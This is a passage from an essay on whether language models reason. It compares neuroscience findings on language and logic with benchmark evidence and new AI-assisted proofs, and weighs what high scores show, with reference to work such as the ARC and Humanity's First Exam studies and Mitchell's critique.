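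Transitive inference was a partial exception. When Wang analysed people and models separately, successful attempts were longer for both, but the two groups still differed in a joint analysis of the problems they shared. This result is uncertain because each model made only five to eight mistakes on the task. The ARC comparison is also limited because the data contain only one attempt per model at each puzzle, so Wang had to compare different models with one another, and different people with one another. The people who persisted may have been better at the puzzles or more motivated.

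A plausible explanation is that people give up when they see little chance of success. Russek, Acosta‐Kane and colleagues (2025), in *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation*, examined more than 12 million games and found that players thought longer in positions where further thought was more useful. The relationship was stronger among better players. The same problems seem to be hard for models and people, but the two seem to follow different rules for when to stop. This is a difference in procedure, though it concerns how reasoning is controlled more than the steps themselves.

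### Where the brain reasons

Fedorenko's group has also studied whether people use the brain's language areas to reason. Kean, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence from formal logical reasoning*, scanned 29 adults with functional MRI, which detects changes in blood oxygen that accompany neural activity. They located each person's language areas by comparing responses to sentences and to lists of made-up words. Then they compared brain activity during harder and easier reasoning, with 17 to 23 people on each task.

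| Comparison | Difference in the language areas' response (% signal change) | P-value |
|---|---|---|
| Reading sentences or made-up words | 1.55 | Below 0.0001 |
| Working out a rule for changing lists of numbers, or applying a given rule | 0.26 | 0.02 |
| Harder or easier syllogisms | −0.04 | 0.71 |
| Harder or easier visual patterns | 0.15 | 0.12 |

The easier syllogisms used *modus ponens*, and the harder ones went from "if p then q" and not-q to not-p. The language areas responded strongly to both, as expected when people have to read them, but no more strongly to the harder ones. This comparison can't rule out that language contributes equally to both kinds of deduction.

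Kean and colleagues partly addressed that worry in their second study, which tested two men who had lost most of their language to severe aphasia. The men struggled greatly with sentences such as "The diver splashed the dolphin", in which grammar alone shows who did what to whom. Yet one worked out 19 of 25 rules for lists of numbers and the other worked out 39 of 40, results comparable to those of healthy people. On the visual patterns, they scored about two standard deviations above the average for their age.

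This is strong evidence that an adult can do some kinds of reasoning with very little language. It doesn't show that a child could learn to reason without language, and the men did not do the syllogisms, which are verbal. *Impaired reasoning and problem-solving in individuals with language impairment* (2015) reports contrary evidence. Kean and colleagues reply that strokes often damage neighbouring areas too, so a person can lose both abilities even if neither depends on the other. For this reason, two people who have lost one ability but kept the other are more informative than many who have lost both.

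In the scans, working out rules engaged the multiple demand network, a set of frontal and parietal areas that respond to many difficult tasks. The syllogisms engaged other frontal and parietal areas instead. In *A human brain network specialized for abstract formal reasoning* (2025), the group describes a network of frontal areas that responds to deduction, induction, visual patterns, multiplication and division. This network is distinct from the language areas, the multiple demand network and the areas for reasoning about physical objects and other people.

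A scan can show that an area is active during a task, but not that the task requires it. Studies of people with brain damage can help determine whether it does. Mole, Ruffle and colleagues (2025) recruited 247 patients with damage to one side of the brain and 81 healthy people for *A right frontal network for analogical and deductive reasoning*. Their example of a deductive question is the one about Mary, John and Michael. They also used questions with no definite answer. For example, if Sarah is smarter than both Diane and Heather, we can't tell whether Diane is smarter than Heather.

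The main analysis compared healthy people with 102 patients whose brain damage was mainly frontal and 74 whose damage was mainly further back. The frontal group did worse than both other groups on analogies, and worse than the healthy group on deductions. The F statistics, which would be around 1 if the groups didn't differ, were 18.9 for analogies and 18.5 for deductions. Damage on the right had a greater effect on analogies than damage on the left, but for deductions this was true only for questions with no definite answer. A right frontal network was also linked to scores on a standard test of solving unfamiliar problems.

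These results don't fully match the scans. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Deductive‐reasoning brain networks*, combined the results of 38 articles on deduction and found activity mainly on the left side of the brain. Perhaps both sides take part, but people can manage better without the left than without the right. Or the right side may be needed mostly for noticing that a question has no answer.

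Even a perfect map of these areas wouldn't show how the brain reasons. Kean and colleagues list several possibilities, including mental pictures of the situation, stored templates for familiar relations, and operations on abstract symbols. *Seeing inferences* favours structured logical forms, because working something out from a silent scene engaged much the same network as verbal reasoning. But we would expect the same overlap if people turned sentences into mental pictures. Nobody can yet show that an artificial network uses the same procedure as the brain, because we don't know which one the brain uses.

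### What this implies for models trained on text

The separation of language from reasoning in the brain doesn't rule out reasoning in a system trained mainly on text. The system learns from text, but its internal states don't have to work like sentences. People's writing records the conclusions they draw, so a network that has to predict that writing may benefit from learning to draw them too. The network could also develop separate parts for language and reasoning. De Varda suggests that reasoning models probably compute in an abstract, non-linguistic form, since their written steps can contain errors or nonsense even when the answer is right.

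Fluency is poor evidence of reasoning. If the two men could reason with little language, and the language areas do little of the reasoning, a system might also have excellent language and little ability to reason. In PsyPost's *Neuroscientists reveal that logical reasoning does not require language*, Kean said that the separation between language and reasoning may help explain both the successes and the characteristic failures of language models.

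Kean and colleagues also ask whether the demands of the two tasks make the separation inevitable or whether it is an accident of evolution. Researchers can test this by training neural networks on both tasks. If the networks usually develop separate parts for them, the separation is probably useful. If one set of units handles both equally well, the separation in brains may exist for reasons that don't apply to machines, such as the resources that long connections require.

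### Predicting the brain and explaining it

Researchers can also compare activity in a network directly with activity in a brain. They give both the same sentences or pictures and use the network's units to predict the brain's response:

predicted response = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ

Each h is the activity of one unit. The researchers choose the weights to fit some of the brain recordings, then test the formula on the rest. The Transmitter's *Trading places* describes Brain-Score, a platform that ranks models by how well they predict neural responses. Other groups train networks on brain recordings from the start. In 2026, Meta, Stanford University and Neuralink released or began building such models, according to The Transmitter's *Future of AI brain models sparks debate* (2026).

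Neuroscientists disagree about whether models that predict brain activity will also help explain how the brain works. Bing Wen Brunton and Patrick Mineault debated this in *The Journal of Neuroscience* in November 2026, along with whether an explanation has to include the body. The computer scientist Ellie Pavlick was sceptical, saying "You can't explain one black box with another black box" in The Brown Daily Herald's *AI foundation models may revolutionize neuroscience* (2026).

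Supporters reply that a good prediction can be a clue to underlying structure. Models trained on brain recordings from some animals can learn to predict brain activity in others, and The Transmitter's *Why neural foundation models work* takes this to suggest that brains share a structure. Toneva (2026), in *Transforming AI models into useful model organisms*, accepts that nobody built language models to explain the brain, but thinks researchers can experiment on them much as biologists do on laboratory animals.

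The sceptics are right that accurate prediction alone doesn't show that two systems work the same way. A table of past tides can be used to predict tomorrow's tide, though it contains nothing about the moon. Very different networks can also fit the same brain recordings about equally well, so a good fit doesn't show which of them works like the brain. Tal Golan, Heiko Schütt and Nikolaus Kriegeskorte recommend choosing pictures or sentences about which the models make conflicting predictions, so that the brain's response counts against at least one of them (Kriegeskorte Lab, *New Publication*, 2026).

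A model's success in predicting brain responses to ordinary sentences may be weak evidence that it reasons as a brain does. It may be predicting mostly the activity of the language areas, and Kean and colleagues' results suggest that these areas do little of the reasoning. A better test would be whether the model can predict recordings from the areas that respond to logic, made while people solve problems that differ only in their logic.

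### Differences in structure and learning

Brains have feedback loops, which a transformer lacks within a single pass. The cup game gives good reason to think this matters, because a network with a fixed number of layers and no loop probably can't follow an arbitrarily long series of swaps. But a model that reads its own written steps has a loop, and so does a looped transformer. Reasoning of unlimited length therefore needs some kind of feedback, but not necessarily the brain's kind. *A recurrent network model of planning explains hippocampal replay and human behavior* studies a network with internal loops that can simulate a route before it moves, and compares how often it does so with how long people think.

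No comparable argument shows that spikes, the pulses neurons send, matter for reasoning. Their timing may matter to a brain, but even McCulloch and Pitts's simple nets could respond to the timing of events, and an ordinary network can represent a time as a number. Spikes may help brains save energy or react quickly. To show that they matter for reasoning, someone would have to find a step in reasoning that only spikes could support.

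A child who hears 20,000 words a day will hear about 73 million in ten years, while a model trained on ten trillion words gets more than 100,000 times as many. This difference counts against the idea that models learn as people do. It also makes a model's success on a problem weaker evidence of reasoning, because so much training data is more likely to contain a similar problem.

Needing more training data than a person needs doesn't show that a model can't reason, since someone who needed a thousand lessons to learn long multiplication would still be able to multiply. *Reasoning in machine vision by learning fast and slow thinking* (2026) contrasts people, who can handle new tasks with little experience by thinking for longer, with conventional networks, which depend on many examples. The need for data would be a serious sign of poor reasoning if models needed as much for each new problem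 as they did for their original training, but Llama3-70B could pick up a pattern of arbitrary words from two examples in its input. Lampinen and colleagues suggest training models on a more human-like amount of language to see whether they still develop human-like biases.

Artificial networks and brains also learn by different rules. Back-propagation sends error signals back through the whole network, whereas a connection in the brain seems to change mainly in response to nearby activity. Neuroscientists disagree about whether brains do anything equivalent to back-propagation. The learning rule affects a network's present abilities only through the weights it produces, so two networks with identical weights and wiring will perform the same calculations even if they learned differently.

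A network's history could still matter to what its states mean, as it does on Mollo and Millière's account, which requires a suitable history of selection but no particular learning rule. The training method can also affect how closely a network resembles people, as Hu and colleagues showed with their imitators.

Language models also lack the bodies and senses through which people learn about the world. Lampinen and colleagues write that direct experience presumably underlies some human beliefs and reasoning, and that people sometimes gesture to help them think. A person who has poured water from a tall glass into a wide one may judge where the water will stop better than someone who has only read about it. It is harder to see why a body would be needed to work out that Mary is braver than Michael, or to make the inference about Malament–Hogarth space-times.

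The stronger argument for a body is that without one, a network's states might not be about anything. If Mollo and Millière's account is right, they can be about something without a body. Human cases don't settle whether reasoning requires a body. People who are blind or deaf from birth can reason, so neither sight nor hearing is necessary, but everyone who has reasoned has had a body and some senses.

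## What human-level performance shows

A blind mathematician and a sighted one can prove the same theorem, so one might ignore a system's construction and judge it only by its results. The argument from performance does this:

1. On many tasks that people solve by reasoning, language models do as well as people or better.
2. The best explanation is that the models reason too.
3. Therefore, the models probably reason.

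Inferring that a model reasons from its human-level performance is an inference to the best explanation, like inferring that Jones is the murderer from the knife in his hand. Blockhead shows that something other than reasoning could in principle produce a model's good results, so the argument depends on how plausible such alternatives are for real models.

### How much a good score proves

The main alternative is a shortcut, meaning any method that gives the right answers on a test without depending on how the premises support the conclusion. A model might remember an answer, for instance, or rely on a pattern that happens to fit the questions. Probability theory gives a rule for comparing the two explanations:

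odds of reasoning after a pass = odds before × (chance of passing by reasoning ÷ chance of passing by a shortcut)

Suppose one person starts out thinking that a model is as likely to reason as to use shortcuts, while a sceptic gives reasoning only a 10 per cent chance. The model then passes a test. With invented figures for three different tests, the two people should now give reasoning these probabilities:

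| Test | Chance of passing by reasoning | Chance of passing by a shortcut | Person who started at 50% | Sceptic who started at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old exam with published answers | 90% | 80% | 53% | 11% |
| New questions of a familiar kind | 90% | 30% | 75% | 25% |
| New problems unlike any published ones | 80% | 2% | 98% | 82% |

Passing the old exam hardly changes either person's mind, but solving the new problems should persuade even the sceptic. In practice, people who disagree about what a test score shows often disagree about how likely a shortcut was to work.

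There is reason to think shortcuts often work on standard tests. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) work at Epoch AI, a research group that studies progress in AI. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, they point out that benchmarks tend to consist of tasks that are easy to grade, and that developers sometimes train models for a particular benchmark, much as schools prepare pupils for an exam.

### The record in 2025 and 2026

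Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 difficult academic questions from many fields. When Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *Humanity's Last Exam*, the best model scored 8 per cent. Google's Gemini 3 later scored 48.4 per cent, according to Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam*. In November 2026 Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 74.2 per cent with tools. Scores have risen rapidly, but some questions test specialist knowledge as much as reasoning, and newer models may have trained on the published questions.

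The International Mathematical Olympiad is a better test of reasoning because its problems are new every year and require proofs. Reasoning models achieved gold-medal scores in 2025. Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis, quoted in Quanta Magazine, wrote that year that even very successful mathematicians may list such a medal on their CVs all their lives.

Models have also improved at unfamiliar tasks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 99.9 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, the set of game-like environments in which GPT-5.5 had kept looking for familiar games such as Tetris and Frogger. Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation said that GPT-6 Astra used actions more efficiently than the human baseline on 96 per cent of the levels. Training on similar environments may have helped, but a model that relied only on games it already knew should not do this well.

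The most impressive results are solutions to problems that no person had solved:

| Date | Result | How it came about |
|---|---|---|
| May 2026 | Disproof of Paul Erdős's 80-year-old conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart | A general-purpose reasoning model from OpenAI |
| September 2026 | Proof that the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force | About 10,000 OpenAI agents working for 88 hours, with a computer-checked proof |
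| November 2026 | Proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture related to the distribution of prime numbers | Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, working with Claude |

The figures for the Navier–Stokes proof come from Live Science's *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (September 2026). Alpöge released the proof of the Riemann hypothesis as 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that independent mathematicians confirmed the proof with several proof-checking programs.

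### What a new proof leaves open

Nobody had written a proof of the Riemann hypothesis before, so Claude can't have copied one whole from its training data. A sceptic has to say that Claude assembled the proof from pieces, and then explain how it found pieces that fitted together over 17 million lines. New proofs are therefore much stronger evidence of reasoning than exam scores are.

They are weaker evidence about how reliably a model reasons, because these systems can try many times. Suppose a model finds a valid argument for some intermediate result only once in 1,000 attempts. If it makes 10,000 independent attempts and a proof checker picks out the valid ones, the chance of at least one success is

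1 − 0.999¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.99995

The finished proof leaves out the failed attempts, as do the proofs that human mathematicians publish.

Blind search is impractical for long proofs, although its success at chess might suggest that extensive search makes reasoning unnecessary. Brute-force search beat Garry Kasparov in the 1990s, which had been hard to imagine, according to Quanta Magazine. But a 100-step proof with ten valid options at each step has 10¹⁰⁰ possible sequences. A computer that had tried a billion sequences a second since the Big Bang would have covered only about 4 × 10²⁶. A proof checker rejects invalid steps, but it doesn't identify which valid ones lead towards the theorem.

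Some part of the system must therefore be good at choosing promising steps. It might apply general principles or rely on similarities to known proofs, and the finished proof doesn't show which. In *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, the mathematician Kit Yates (2026) suggests that this may be mathematics' "Move 37" moment, a reference to a surprising move the Go program AlphaGo played in 2016. AlphaGo also combined search with neural networks that had learned which moves were promising.

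People may have supplied some of the ideas too. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up its approach to Navier–Stokes after hearing about his unpublished work with Alpöge. OpenAI denies having seen that work. Using a known method wouldn't rule out reasoning, since mathematicians often do the same, but it would make the achievement less independent.

Classicists could add that Lean is the kind of rule-governed symbol system they have in mind. If a network proposes steps and Lean checks them, the network may not be doing all the reasoning. The disproof of Erdős's conjecture is better evidence about a network working alone. When Quanta Magazine asked whether the proof had depended on methods outside the model's chain of thought, such as checking by Lean, Sébastien Bubeck replied that people don't use Lean when they reason. If he meant that the model had no such help, a network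 produced a long, correct and original argument by itself.

In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, the philosophers De Toffoli and Duede object that a real proof has to be intelligible and give people insight. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis doesn't yet do this. *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics* (Romero, 2026) reports that Alpöge's attempt at a readable version ran to more than 250,000 pages, and that Alpöge called it an "unreadable travesty of slop". This is a good reason for mathematicians to want a better proof. But whether people can follow an argument doesn't settle whether reasoning produced it, and the Lean code establishes that the hypothesis is true.

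### Right answers from unintended rules

A test result doesn't prove whether a system has an ability, because the system can fail despite having the ability or pass without it.

Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) found both problems in a single Santa Fe Institute study, *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*. They used 480 ARC-type coloured-grid puzzles, each with a few examples and built around a simple concept such as "inside and outside". They also asked for the rule behind each answer and judged whether it matched the one the puzzle's designers intended.

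The people saw pictures. The models saw rows of numbers, with each number standing for a colour, and could run Python code.

| Solver | Correct answers | Share of correct answers with an unintended or wrong rule |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | About 27% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | About 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | About 19% |
| People | 73% | About 7% |

In one puzzle, the answer was the colour in the middle. Claude Sonnet 4 instead proposed taking the second smallest of the numbers that occurred least often. This rule fitted the examples and gave the right answer, but only because of which numbers happened to stand for which colours.

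The models scored much lower when they saw pictures instead, but they often found the intended rule and then failed to apply it. o3 gave the intended rule for 40 per cent of the puzzles but produced the correct grid for only 29.2 per cent. Accuracy therefore overstated the models' grasp of the intended concepts when the puzzles were given as numbers and understated it when they were given as pictures.

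The comparison with people is less certain. The researchers couldn't classify about 19 per cent of the rules behind people's correct answers. If all of those were unintended or wrong, which is unlikely, people's share would rise to about 26 per cent, almost the same as o3's. People who saw only pictures also couldn't exploit the numbers.

A model that uses an unintended rule may still be reasoning. Claude's rule was odd, but finding a rule that fits several examples and applying it to a new case is reasoning by permissive standards. Beger and colleagues don't call such rules incorrect. Their results are evidence against the narrower claim that high scores on these puzzles show that models use the same abstractions as people.

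Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) later looked for abstractions inside models with public weights. In *ConceptARC at Scale*, they generated 1,600 new puzzles of this type and gave the models ten test grids per puzzle. The models' internal states grouped the puzzles by operation, such as recolouring, removing or moving objects, even when the specific rules were very different. This suggests the models had formed general representations of those operations.

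Yet even the best model solved all ten grids for fewer than 24 per cent of the puzzles. The most accurate model overall got about 63 per cent of individual grids right. If it had been equally likely to solve every grid, it would have solved all ten for only about 1 per cent of puzzles. The gap between that and the best model's result suggests that models have a dependable method for some puzzles and an unreliable one, or none, for others.

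### Easy questions and repeated tries

In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested how consistently models answer questions that most people find easy, such as how many of the coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. They wrote 136 sets of four similar questions and asked each question six times. They then calculated how often a model would answer all four questions in a set correctly on four tries each, or 16 correct answers in a row.

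The top five models scored 96 to 98 per cent on a single try, but averaged 86 per cent when all 16 answers had to be right. The best, GPT-6.2 Astra, fell from 97.8 to 92.4 per cent.

Much of this drop comes from requiring 16 correct answers in a row. If GPT-6.2 Astra had a 2.2 per cent chance of error on every try, it would manage this only 70 per cent of the time. It did better because its mistakes were concentrated on a few questions. The questions were also unusually hard for models, since Kelly and colleagues kept only those that some earlier model had got wrong.

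They conclude that top models rarely fail because they lack an ability, partly because these models could solve nearly every set of questions at least once in 16 tries. That is a low standard, since someone guessing the answers to yes-or-no questions would meet it more than 99.99 per cent of the time. A better reason is that failure on one question only weakly predicted failure on the others in its set. When a model failed anywhere in a set, it most often had trouble with only one question and answered the other three correctly every time. A model that couldn't count objects at all should have failed more widely.

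About 73 per cent of the wrong answers came from visual errors, such as miscounting overlapping objects. Extra written reasoning did little to prevent these. At high effort, Gemini 4 Carbon's consistency score rose from 55 to 97.5 per cent on mathematical and symbolic questions, but only from 67 to 70 per cent on visual ones. Most of the errors are therefore weak evidence about reasoning.

Some failures, however, are relevant to whether the model reasons. In 8 per cent of the wrong answers, the model accepted a false premise or solved a well-known puzzle instead of the altered version it was given. Millière and Buckner mention similar failures on variations of the trick question about whether a kilogram of metal is heavier than a kilogram of feathers. One would expect approximate retrieval to produce these mistakes, though people who answer too quickly also make them.

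People also made mistakes on this exam. They answered the final version's original questions correctly 90.8 per cent of the time, even though Kelly and colleagues had removed any question that fewer than three in four people solved. Nobody measured how often people would answer 16 questions in a row correctly. If they were equally likely to make a mistake each time, they would do so only about 21 per cent of the time, although their mistakes would probably cluster too.

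People and models also had difficulty with different subjects. Before the researchers removed the harder questions, people did worst on mathematics and reasoning, at 76 to 77 per cent, and best on vision, at 84 per cent. Models did best on mathematics and worst on vision. If mistakes on easy logical questions proved that a system can't reason, they would count more strongly against people than against the best models.

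Human errors aren't all random slips, either. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) describes an experiment that included questions such as where Chicago is relative to Ali if Ali faces it and then turns right. When the researchers repeated questions that people had got wrong, the second answers were moderately consistent with the first. Some people evidently had a mistaken way of thinking about a certain kind of question. This counts against their competence at that kind of question, but nobody would conclude that they can't reason. It's only fair to treat a model's repeated mistakes the same way.

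### Research work at Epoch

Models do less well on tasks that have no single correct answer. Epoch AI gave them tasks from its own work, such as planning research projects and designing graphics, and judged the results by the standards it applies to its staff. In October 2026 the highest-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65 per cent. A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of six models had met the staff standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 per cent and Claude Fable 5.2 about 82 per cent, although the two scored almost the same on Epoch's index of benchmark results.

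The models tended to reuse existing ideas, rely on their first attempts and have trouble picking out the most important findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people.

Failing to meet this standard doesn't show that a model can't reason, because the tasks also require taste, background knowledge and a sense of what colleagues need. Many intelligent people would fail them on their first day. But the failure to improve on first attempts is relevant to the reflective reasoning that Boghossian describes, because a model that consistently favours its own work over better work seems to check its conclusions poorly. This weakness may not show in mathematics when a program like Lean does the checking.

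### What performance means on each account of reasoning

How strongly a good result suggests that a system reasons also depends on what counts as failing to reason. On permissive accounts, a system fails to reason when it uses a shortcut, and shortcuts should rarely solve problems with a new structure. The results in mathematics are therefore strong evidence that the systems that produced them combine premises by fairly general procedures. They aren't evidence that the systems reach every answer this way, since a system can keep its shortcuts alongside a general method, as Wu and colleagues' network did.

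Performance is much weaker evidence of whether a network meets Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's stricter standard. A network without sentence-like constituents might solve the same problems as one that has them, so even an excellent score would hardly help to tell them apart. Causal interventions would be more useful.

Performance matters least on accounts of reasoning that require a grasp of reasons. Searle stipulates that the Chinese room's answers are as good as a native speaker's. In the formula, a good score is then equally likely with or without understanding, so the ratio is 1 and no score, even on a better exam, can change the odds.

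Boghossian's taking condition is slightly different. If appreciating that premises support a conclusion affects what a thinker does, it should show in behaviour. Such a thinker should be able, for instance, to reject a tempting but bad argument and to give up a conclusion on learning that it doesn't follow. Doing this would be some evidence of appreciation. But a defender of the condition could say that a mechanism without appreciation might do the same, and then they could no longer count performance as evidence either.

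### Melanie Mitchell's position

Mitchell accepts that reasoning models work, but thinks they may be "right for the wrong reasons". She told Quanta Magazine that people want "the right answer for the right reason" so they can trust these systems, including in areas where nobody can easily check the answer. She compared them to AlphaFold, Google's program for predicting protein shapes, which is very useful even though nobody knows exactly what statistical associations it relies on.

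In Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), Mitchell describes AI as an "alien intelligence" that works through non-human mechanisms. She argues that researchers lack adequate ways to measure it and should adapt the methods psychologists use with babies and animals. One of her cautionary examples is Clever Hans, a horse in the early 1900s that seemed to do arithmetic, tapping out answers with a hoof. A psychologist found that Hans was responding to small, unintended movements by the questioner, and usually failed when the questioner didn't know the answer.

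Her advice about methods is good because, as her group's study shows, anyone who looked only at o3's score would have overestimated how often it used the intended concepts. Bubeck replied that it is more productive to talk about what models can do. That doesn't answer her, because what a model can do in a new situation depends on how it got the right answers in the old ones.

The case against her position is stronger for new mathematics. Hans needed a questioner who knew the answer, and nobody knew how to prove the Riemann hypothesis. AlphaFold is also a poor comparison for a system that writes proofs, because it predicts a shape without giving an argument for it. A proof consists of reasons, and a computer can confirm that each line follows from earlier ones. The system might still have found the proof by a process very different from the argument it wrote, but this is often true of people,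 who may start from a hunch and justify it afterwards.

An "alien" mechanism isn't necessarily wrong, either. A model that solves a grid puzzle by sorting arbitrary colour codes gets the answer for the wrong reason, because its rule would fail if someone renumbered the colours. If an unusual rule survived such changes, it would just be a different reason. Neuroskeptic (2026), in *AI and Human Self-Understanding*, adds that the early chatbot ELIZA was much simpler than it looked, whereas researchers who look inside modern models find as much complexity as the models' behaviour suggests. That complexity makes it less likely that one simple trick explains the results, as one did with Hans, though it doesn't amount to reasoning by itself, since a huge collection of shortcuts would be complex too.

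Mitchell's group tested models from 2025, and newer ones may rely less on accidental features of a puzzle. A score of 99.9 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 can't show whether they do, because it is another measure of performance. Researchers could learn more by giving a new model the same grid puzzles several times, with different numbers or letters standing for the colours. If the model has found the intended rule, only the symbols in its answers should change.
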